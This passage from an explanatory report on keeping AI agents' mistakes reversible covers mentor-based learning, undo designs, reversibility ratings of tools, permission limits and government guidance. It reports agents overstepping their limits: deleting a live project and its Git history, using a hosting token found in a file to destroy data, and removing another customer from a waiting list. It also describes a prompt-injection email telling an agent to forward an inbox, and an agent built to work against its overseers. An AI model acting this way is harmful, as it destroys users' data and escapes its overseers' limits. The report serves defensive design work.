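As the number of steps T grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor should both approach 0. The learner never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Without further assumptions, a learner that rarely asks for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid mistakes it cannot recover from. For any learner that asks on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which a perfectly safe policy exists but the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose a learner faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It will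 have asked nothing about at least 9,000 sections, and if it guesses in those, it will be wrong about half the time, or about 450,000 times. Even if only one wrong guess in 40,000 causes a catastrophe on average, the learner has about a one in 77,000 chance of completing all million steps without one.

The positive result rests on three main assumptions:

- Similar situations have similar risks. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L.
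- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could master if no mistake were fatal. (The technical condition limits how many different patterns of behaviour the class can produce.)
- The learner can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which it updates by asking at random moments. It also asks whenever the nearest comparable situation is farther away than a threshold r. The learning method limits the number of times M that the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the threshold limits the harm each disagreement can do:

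added risk of catastrophe ≤ M × L × r

As T grows, the algorithm uses a smaller r, so each disagreement matters less. A smaller r also means more questions, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that r can shrink fast enough for the added risk to approach 0 and slowly enough for the share of questions to approach 0 too. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor causes catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

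The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to environments where actions permanently change what happens next, and to learners that have to earn rewards as well as stay safe. The learner's performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help still falls toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows. But the fall can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the share falls roughly as T to the power −1 ÷ (2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a learner asks on about 3% of a million steps when n is 1, and on about half of them when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

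### What carries over to language-model agents

A deployed language-model agent usually doesn't learn in the sense used here. Its model stays fixed while it works, so it doesn't need to try every action, and the theorem about endless exploration doesn't apply to it directly. It also starts with much more knowledge than the learner with the two buttons. For example, a model trained on database manuals can predict what a delete command does before the agent runs one.

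Developers can train an agent in a copy of a system that they reset after every mistake, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still face new situations once it is in use. An agent that then runs an unfamiliar command to see what happens faces the two-button problem again. Agents do explore this way within a single task, by retrying failed commands and looking for workarounds.

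The assumption that similar situations have similar risks is also doubtful on a computer. In the September 2026 deletion, the Windows junctions looked like ordinary folders, but deleting through them destroyed the live project. A learner that compared folders only by name and appearance would have found the deletion familiar and had no reason to ask for help. The difference would have been obvious if its description of the files had also recorded where each folder led.

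Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a relative of AUP to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores a proposed action a and a cautious alternative a₀, such as doing nothing, and the penalty adds up the differences. The agent takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution, with α as the target loss rate and η as the size of the adjustment:

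new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

If α is 1%, a full loss raises λ by 99 times as much as a harmless action lowers it, so the increases and decreases cancel out when one action in 100 causes a full loss. The method works however situations arise, provided that enough caution would eventually prevent losses. Overman and Bayati tested it on software repairs and text-based games, and the rate of violations came close to the target in both. The software test used an agent deliberately made to work against its overseers, so that test is weaker evidence about accidents.

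The method avoids the impossible calculation over all states, but it guarantees only a long-run average. A target of 1% allows about 100 full losses in 10,000 actions, and deleting a company counts the same as any other full loss. The system also becomes more cautious only after a loss. This works for frequent, minor errors, such as unwanted edits that someone can reverse, but gives little protection against a single command that does irreparable damage.

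Asking for help seems more promising, since people already supervise many agents, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, most failures on tasks that became unsound partway through came after the agent had read the evidence of a problem. Supervision also usually differs from the kind in the theory. For example, Summer Yue's email agent was supposed to propose deletions and wait for her approval, which made her a mentor who only vetoes.

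These methods mostly treat mistakes as a result of ignorance, so they increase caution where the learner lacks experience. But an erratic agent can also make a mistake in a situation it has handled correctly many times, and a rule that calls for help only in unfamiliar situations won't catch it. Even if such mistakes are rare, the risk adds up as the agent repeats familiar actions.

The pre-action test in *Leave no Trace* is more useful here, because it applies to every action, familiar or not. A program outside the model could run a similar test and block any action unless it expects someone could reverse it. If the people who run the database or payment system can state in advance which operations they can undo, the program wouldn't have to learn from past damage the way Eysenbach's robots did.

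## Which agent actions can be undone?

A program that blocks irreversible actions needs to know which actions those are, and the name of a command doesn't settle this.

### Four actions and three conditions

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration to four actions an agent might take. The outsiders in the last column are people who have seen, received or acted on the change.

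| Action | Full record | Authority to write it back | No outsider involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Yes, if a copy of the old version exists | Yes, if the agent can still write to the file | Yes |
| Delete a customer database | Only if a backup survives | Often only the hosting company has it | No, once customers notice |
| Pay a supplier | Yes, in the account history | No, the supplier now has the money | No |
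| Email a customer | Yes, the customer had no such email | No, the agent can't reach into the customer's mailbox | No |

Only the file edit can easily meet all three conditions. The payment is perfectly recorded, which shows that a detailed record doesn't make an action reversible. The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition, because only Railway could write the data back and the loss had already affected car-rental customers.

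### How systems keep a way back

The simplest method is to save a snapshot, a copy of the state at one moment, before the action. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share a system, gives the example of a command that deletes a whole database and leaves nothing to rebuild it from. Each tool in this design therefore has three parts. The first saves everything the reversal will need, such as the database's structure and rows. The second carries out the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. No script can reverse an external email or payment, so the software holds these back until every agent ahead in the order has committed its work.

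A version history keeps earlier versions, so a user can return to the last one before a mistake. William Baude recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox this way. A history stored next to the files is less useful because a deletion can reach it too. The one in September 2026 reached the folder that held the project's Git history.

With delayed deletion, the system hides an item at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. A mistaken deletion can be undone if somebody notices it before that period ends.

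An agent can also work on a staged copy, so that nothing takes effect until the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the agent changes a shadow copy of the files while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the software checks the task as a whole, then either applies everything or discards it. This can catch a problem that no single step reveals. For example, an agent might leak a secret key by summarising logs that contain it and posting the summary to a chat channel. In a test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The test mostly concerned breaches of policy, so it provides less evidence about honest mistakes that break no rule. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only record the effect or help to compensate for it.

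A database transaction is an older form of staging. It groups commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the transaction commits, the database can roll it back, which discards the changes. After the commit, the rollback command does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that commits each update before it responds to the agent. When they sent the rollback command, there was no open transaction to reverse.

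### A booking that fails halfway

A transaction works well inside one database, but no single database controls the airline, hotel and card company involved in a travel booking. A saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987, divides such a job into steps that each take effect immediately. The designer prepares a compensating action for every step. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

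Suppose a travel agency's agent books a trip in four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a flight | Cancel it | A $30 fee |
| 2 | Charge the customer $500 | Refund $500 | Some days without the money |
| 3 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel it | Nothing |
| 4 | Email the itinerary | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

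The hotel is full, so step 3 fails. The program refunds the $500 and then cancels the flight. The agency has lost $30 and the customer has no trip, but nobody has received a false confirmation, because the email was the last step. *Revisable by Design* recommends this kind of ordering, with irreversible steps as late as possible.

A worse failure occurs if the card company takes the money in step 2 but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error, and as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains, an error doesn't prove that the action had no effect. If the agent tries again, the customer pays $500 twice. When the hotel then turns out to be full, the program refunds the one charge it has on record, and the customer has still lost $500. If the agent treats the charge as failed and cancels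 the flight, the customer has paid $500 for nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested lost confirmations on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each task was run in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation withheld. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but only 46.7% of the paired runs with the confirmation withheld. Commercial models also did worse when the confirmation was withheld. When the program around the model followed a fixed rule of repeating failed calls, it caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. That figure reflects the program's design as much as the model's judgment.

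The standard remedy for duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. With keys, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% on the subscription task and from 65% to 100% on the wire transfer. But the server has to support them, and only three of the 12 tasks used services that did. Across all 12, duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of trials.

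Compensating actions can also fail partway, a failure type that Sah and colleagues list but didn't test. Sagas are harder to reverse when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with other agents that acted between those steps.

### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi turned their conditions into a five-level rating system, Reversibility Classes, which they published in November 2026. Each level has a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

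| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

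The rating can depend on the details of a call. A tool gets R4 until someone has rated it. An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the original rating applies. The classifier checks that the operator has confirmed the save, but it doesn't make the copy or test whether the copy is complete.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They placed 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore includes more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These ratings are drafts prepared with AI help, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool.

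Tool makers can publish hints about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and found that 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different rating. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. Ten of the tools in R4 had hints describing them as read-only. Part of the disagreement arises because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable. A firm that relied on the hints alone would let agents use 20 tools without the approval that the draft ratings would require, though either source could be wrong about a particular tool.

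The only human check of the ratings gives them limited support. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, he gave 75 the same rating as the draft, 67 a higher one and six a lower one. His ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the draft placed at the extremes, R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools that the draft listed as exactly restorable, he confirmed one. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate would probably be higher for the full list.

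The review was done by one coauthor, who is not an independent judge, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved ratings that an AI system had suggested. At least one suggestion was wrong, since it treated a browser tool that could write a file as harmless. The review therefore can't show which ratings are right. Many of the disagreements were about the second and third conditions, which are whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

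### When undo erases a colleague's work

An undo that works as designed can still cause a new loss. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's edit. The undo would still count as a success if the only criterion were matching the file's earlier state, because the restored file matched it exactly.

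Two safer methods avoided the loss. One was a guard that restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Because the colleague had changed it, the guard left the file alone. The other was a three-way merge, which compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge couldn't separate their edits and left the file unchanged, so a person would have to resolve the conflict.

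The same problem appeared in other tools. An agent created a database table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. In Git, a colleague saved a new version of a project after the agent had saved one. The documented undo command steps back by one version, so it removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file remained on disk.

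Waghmare and Sufi used small files they had created for the tests, chose cases likely to reveal problems, and made the edits one after another, not simultaneously. The experiments show that undo can destroy later work, but not how often it does. They also give a reason to find mistakes quickly, since restoring a snapshot would erase more legitimate work the longer an error goes unnoticed.

### Looking for a way back before acting

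A fixed rating may not suit the circumstances of a particular call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) therefore searches for a way to undo each change when an agent proposes it. A person first lists, for each tool, the other tools that can reverse or compensate for its effects. The program combines these entries into a sequence of reversing actions and checks whether the current state meets some of their conditions. An exact inverse scores up to 1, and a compensation scores less if it involves a greater loss. An action scores 0 if it uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system.

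A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Three steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 give the sequence a score of 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80. If any step scores 0, the sequence scores 0 and the program blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. Compared with no safety check, average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, fell in nine and hardly changed in one. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the program often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted, and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A firm can't ban every irreversible action, because customers ask for many of them.

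The airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed nearly every reversing action from the program's list, so it refused almost all changes. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They also never ran the reversing actions to see whether they worked. Task scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented.

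*Revisable by Design* classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible, without scoring them. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, although the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. It counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in R4. The two classifications differ on whether a correction is good enough, which depends on the content. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record.

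The paper argues that no amount of planning can reduce these costs once the agent has acted, since even a better model can't unsend an email. But a better method can reduce unnecessary undoing. The researchers had a user change the request partway through a simulated task. Their method went back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new request, while a simpler one undid everything and started again. The results were about equally good (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), but the first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second. The tools were simulated and correctly labeled, so the test didn't show what happens when an agent misjudges whether it can reverse an action.

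### Undo as a second chance

An erratic agent may succeed at a task on its third attempt, but irreversible actions usually rule out trying again from the same starting point. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an undo function can help. It describes a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. Some of the agents can only read, one can make changes, and another undoes those changes if they make things worse.

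Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and gives it a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. For example, STRATUS would keep a repair that raised the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowered it to 9, but if a repair raised the severity from 15 to 30, the undo agent would bring it back to 15. STRATUS refuses or replaces commands it can't reverse. Instead of deleting a file, for instance, it moves it to backup storage. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure, which removes one source of erratic behaviour.

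With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one benchmark when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It solved only two with a single attempt at each, and three when it could try again but not undo, apparently because the failed repairs had left the systems harder to fix. In a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But that result is less impressive because, in eight problems, STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, often persist after a restart.

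Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never ends up above its starting level if undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof covers only the states before and after each repair, so customers could still lose service during a repair, while the severity stands at 30. STRATUS stops its own agents from making changes at the same time, but a human engineer could still change the system during a repair, which would bring back the problem of the colleague's lost paragraph.

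### What undo cannot reach

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next and found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27. That count combines three abilities: correcting the agent's memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three and matters most for accidents. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what resources it took. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial agents lack an undo function.

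Restoring only the agent can repeat the damage. Suppose an agent makes a payment, then crashes, and its operator restores it from a copy saved before the payment. The agent's record no longer includes the payment, so it pays again. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues that addresses this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects, which the restored agent checks instead of resending the request.

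No software can undo other harms, such as the hours a hospital spends without its systems. Undoing an error also depends on someone noticing it while a copy from before the error still exists. If a wrong value enters a database in January and the owner keeps backups for 30 days, every copy contains the error by March. An agent with permission to delete the backups could make recovery impossible.

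A promise of undo may also lead people to give agents more authority. Chen and colleagues propose guaranteed undo as a way for operators to let agents change critical systems without risking a worse outcome, and they say it allows an agent to attempt ambitious repairs. Reversibility Classes also ties authority to undo by letting a tool in R1 act without asking.

The extra authority can outweigh the benefit of undo if people overestimate how well undo works. In the earlier example, an agent with $1 million at stake and a 90% chance of repair had an expected lasting loss of $100 per action. Suppose the firm buys an undo system advertised as having a 99% chance of repair, and extends the agent's access to systems worth $10 million. If the advertised rate is correct, the expected loss is still $100, but the worst single loss is ten times as large. If the true chance of repair is still 90%, the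 expected loss rises to $1,000, and the firm would have been safer without the undo system.

Neither team tested whether people grant wider permissions when they trust an undo function, so this concern is plausible but lacks direct evidence. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Besides their three conditions, they would require a verified recovery procedure and protection for later work.

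## What should an agent be permitted to do?

Undo repairs only some kinds of damage, and only after the agent has done it. A narrower permission can prevent the damage altogether. Computer scientists worked out the main principles long before AI agents existed. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information on shared computers, and three of them bear directly on agents:

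- **Least privilege:** every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. The main reason they gave was to limit the damage from accidents and errors.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** the system should refuse anything that nobody has explicitly allowed. If someone leaves an entry off a list of allowed actions, a user soon complains. If someone leaves an entry off a list of forbidden actions, nobody may notice until a program does the damage.
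- **Separation of privilege:** an important action should require two keys that different people or programs hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident is enough.

### Requests and limits

An instruction such as "never delete production data" is part of the model's input. The model usually follows it, but the database doesn't receive it and checks only the account's permissions. Permissions therefore limit what an agent can do even when the model fails to follow its instructions, for whatever reason.

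*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) compares safety instructions in a prompt to an unenforced security policy. Fokou expects such a policy to work against accidental misuse but not against attackers or systematic failures. The experiments by Ying and colleagues suggest that prompt instructions are unreliable against accidents too. Agents broke rules that had dropped out of their record, and three models broke a rule they could still read.

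In Bouke's terms, instructions make an agent less likely to attempt an out-of-scope action, and permissions make such an attempt less likely to take effect. Suppose a good instruction cuts the chance of a destructive attempt to one in 100,000 per action. Over 50,000 actions, the chance of at least one attempt is still about 39%. If the agent's account can't run the destructive command, any such attempt will fail.

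IMDA advises firms to block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. It still accepts safeguards that rely on a model's judgment where nobody can write a fixed rule, as with harmful content. A permission doesn't limit an agent that can change it, so the agent must not control its own account.

### Which limit blocks which error

Each kind of limit blocks some mistakes and lets others through.

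| Limit | Example | Error it blocks | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent can change only one table | Emptying a different table | Deleting the wrong rows in that table |
| Duration | The permission expires after an hour | Using leftover access in a later task | A mistake within the hour |
| Amount | No refund above $200 | Refunding $5,000 instead of $50 | Refunding $50 to the wrong customer |
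| Rate | Ten deletions a minute | A runaway script | The first few deletions |
| Separate test and production credentials | Production rejects the test credential | Mistaking production for the test copy | Using a production credential found elsewhere |
| Narrow tool | A tool that archives one order replaces the command line | A wrong path or an unexpected side effect | Archiving the wrong order |
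| Spending cap | $1,000 a day in total | A loop of small payments | One wrong payment below the cap |
| Backups under different authority | Only the hosting company can delete them | Destroying data and backups together | Losing changes made since the last backup |
| Two-party authorisation | Two people approve each production change | One party's mistake | A mistake that both overlook |

Limits work best in combination. An agent that can refund up to $200 at a time, with no daily cap, could repeat the same refund 10,000 times and lose $2 million.

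Where the limit applies also matters. The script behind the September 2026 deletion ran for 103 seconds. If the file system had enforced a limit of ten deletions a minute, fewer than 20 files would have been lost. A limit on the agent's tool calls would not have slowed the deletions, because the whole script would have counted as one call.

The Singapore guide describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential for that cycle only. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use, limits expense claims, and caps the total transfer at the base payroll plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent checks each action against these limits and blocks any that break them. If the base payroll were $400,000 and the margin 5%, the hardware would block a transfer of ten times the payroll but allow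 an overpayment of up to $20,000.

With two-party authorisation, the second party should be unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies, suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents running on the same model give less protection than the same number of independent approvers would, because their errors are correlated. Whether human approval works in practice is a separate question.

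### A database agent before and after

A hypothetical online shop runs a maintenance agent at night. The agent deletes expired login sessions, rebuilds indexes (structures that speed up searches) and reports how full the disk is. To save time, the shop has given it an administrator's account.

Suppose restoring lost data from last night's backup would cost the firm $200,000, and losing the backups as well would cost $10 million. The table gives the blast radius of each permission, which is the most damage a single action it permits can do.

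| What the agent can do | Worst single action | Blast radius | What the firm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete any row | Empty the orders table | $200,000 | Allows deletion only of sessions that expired over 30 days ago |
| Delete whole tables | Delete the customer table | $200,000 | Removes the permission |
| Delete old backups | Delete every backup | Nothing at once, but the next data loss costs $10 million | Gives backups to a separate account |
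| Grant permissions | Give itself back a permission | Nothing at once, but it can cancel the other limits | Removes the permission |
| Rebuild indexes at any time | Block the shop at its busiest | $50,000 | Allows rebuilding only from 2 to 4 a.m. |
| Run any command on the server | Erase the disks that hold the data and backups | $10 million | Replaces the command line with three tools, one for each job |
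| Read a hosting token in a settings file | Delete the storage volume and its backups | $10 million | Cancels the token and keeps its replacement out of the agent's reach |
| Read a payment key in an old script | Refund the entire balance | $1.5 million | Cancels the key and deletes the script |

A firm that reviews only the agent's own account would miss the last two rows, because the token and the key belong to other accounts. The PocketOS agent did its damage with such a token. The firm has to search every file the agent can read for credentials and find out what each one can do. It also has to cancel the old credentials instead of just moving them, since copies may survive in logs or in the agent's record. A hosting service could add protection by checking which program presents a credential. The security agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and rejecting any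 agent or key that is not in a central register.

Before the changes, one command could cost the firm $10 million. Afterwards, the most damaging thing the agent can do is start an index rebuild that blocks the shop from 2 a.m. until the database cancels it at 4 a.m. If each hour offline at night costs $2,000, the largest possible loss is $4,000, which is 2,500 times smaller than before, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often. To reduce the expected loss from a $10 million mistake by the same factor by improving only the model, the firm would need one that made this mistake 2,500 times less often.

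The $4,000 figure depends on the new tools working. A bug in the date check could delete current sessions and log every customer out. The firm's administrators still hold the permissions the agent lost, and they make mistakes too. The best experimental support for restricting an account's permissions comes from Kaya and colleagues, whose agents lost no original production rows on Valkey when they ran with fewer permissions.

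### Systems that write the rules for each task

The shop's agent does the same three jobs every night, so a person can write its permissions once. A general assistant gets a different request each time. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids calling a tool with particular arguments, such as sending a message to one named recipient, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

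In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent can only search for that email. The list says to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, finds that the new rules would allow calls the old ones did not, so the change has to wait for approval. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that recipient. This change only narrows the rules, so it takes effect immediately. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the attempt fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

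Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant such instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the system automatically approved every rule change that widened the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes there widened permissions, so the reviewer had few requests to consider. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, blocked fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

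*Progent* is only indirect evidence about accidents. Attacks often push an agent to make a call that its task doesn't require. Some accidents also involve such a call, such as deleting a storage volume to fix a login problem, and the rules should block both. But in many accidents, the agent uses a tool that the task requires and gives it a wrong value. If the agent is asked to delete a staging volume but names the production volume, and the model that writes the rules makes the same mistake, the rules will allow the deletion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too broad.

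*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to an earlier version of Progent. People make errors when they write rules by hand, and automatic updates could loosen the rules after the agent reads malicious text. The solver resolves the second objection as long as someone reviews the changes it identifies as loosening the rules. The first objection still applies to any rules that a firm writes itself.

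Fokou's PARALLAX, a 2026 design, runs the model in one process and carries out its actions in another, with a validator between them that the model cannot modify. It also saves the existing state before a destructive action. Fokou tested it by sending 280 harmful calls straight to the validator, as if an attacker had complete control of the model. The default settings caused no false alarms and blocked 98.9% of the harmful calls, missing about three. The strictest settings blocked all 280. Because the test bypasses the model, it can't measure how many tasks an agent would complete under these controls, or how often the validator would catch an honest mistake that looks like ordinary work.

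### A security system limited to reversible actions

Responding to a break-in is a hard case for narrow permissions, because delay helps the intruder but a wrong response can shut down the business. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system that looks for intruders who use stolen credentials to move between a company's computers. A trained program chooses what to investigate, and a language model explains the result to a human analyst. The system's authority depends on the type of action:

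- It can gather information, such as logs, without approval.
- It can take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second language model has checked the evidence.
- It needs a person's approval for steps that the designers class as irreversible or high-stakes, such as wiping data or disconnecting a computer.

The system must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, and test the action on a simulated copy of the network first. The paper is inconsistent about reversible steps, since it also says the system can't change the network at all without human approval.

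Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured the system's speed and how well it detected attacks, but they report no tests of the reversal scripts, the simulated network or the sorting of actions into reversible and irreversible. The system loaded 24 million login records in 14.2 minutes and took a median of 6.3 seconds to show the analyst a recommendation, not counting the time the analyst needs to decide. On eight days of data not used in training, 91% of its alarms were correct and it detected 87% of the attack events.

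That sorting matters because about one alarm in 11 in the detection results was false. A system that acted on every alarm would regularly act against innocent users. The owner of a wrongly quarantined mailbox might miss an urgent message before it is reopened, while a wrongly wiped computer may be impossible to restore.

### What narrow permissions cost

The most obvious drawback of restricting an agent's permissions is that it becomes less useful. If a database table becomes corrupted at 3 a.m., the shop's agent can no longer repair it, so someone has to get up and do it. Stability Solutions, another company in the Singapore guide, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible. This lets them warn engineers that a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign, which agents restricted to one department could not do. The company gives the agent that talks to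 outsiders only a selected set of data.

Permissions also tend to widen over time. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews that access only when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on it, so restricting it later would be more disruptive. Similarly, if a firm grants an agent one extra permission a month and never withdraws any, the agent has 24 extra permissions after two years, even if its job hasn't changed. If each extra permission expired after a month, the agent would have only one at a time.

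For some tasks, nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. An agent investigating a fault may not know which system to examine until it reads the logs. IMDA notes that most current authorisation systems use fixed permissions, while agents may need ones that change with the task. A firm can start the agent with read-only access and let it request more, as Progent does, but each request takes time and someone has to judge it. If people approve these requests without thinking, the agent will end up with broad access anyway.

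A user also can't set all the relevant limits. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list during a user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The list's operator was better placed to prevent it, by allowing each customer's agent to change only that customer's entry.

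### What official guidance recommends

Two documents from 2026 give detailed advice on agents' permissions. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January, according to its digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), and expanded it in May. Agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

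| | Singapore's framework | The six security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Depends on a risk assessment, and can include payments | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only |
| Access | The minimum for the task, for a limited time or session | The minimum for the task, and never broad or unrestricted |
| Upper limit | Normally no more than the person who authorises the agent has | No agent may change its own permissions |
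| Identity | A unique identity for each agent, in a central record | A unique identity with its own keys, in a central register |
| High-stakes actions | Human approval | Human approval, together with agreement among several agents |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Advice |

The main disagreement is about which tasks are suitable for agents. The Singapore guide presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good controls, but the agencies' advice seems to rule it out because payroll involves sensitive data and large payments. Their advice is safer but harder to follow, because firms often want agents for this kind of work. One of the agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), itself published advice in July on agents in cyber defence, which is rarely low-risk. It suggests live monitoring and a way to halt the agent.

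Singapore's upper limit offers little protection when the person in charge is an administrator. According to the press account of the AWS outage, Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it may have stayed within that limit and still had far more authority than a small bug fix required. Least privilege is stricter because it gives an agent only the access its task requires, whoever assigns the task.

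Neither document creates binding duties. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm that ignores the advice may therefore still be liable under other laws for damage its agents cause. Firms can make parts of the advice binding on their suppliers by contract, and IMDA recommends settling security duties this way.

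Some industries have binding limits, such as the SEC's rule for brokers with direct access to US exchanges. Neither document requires the online shop to set such limits, so it could legally leave its agent able to delete every backup unless another law or a contract forbids it.

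## Can approval and checking stop a harmful action in time?

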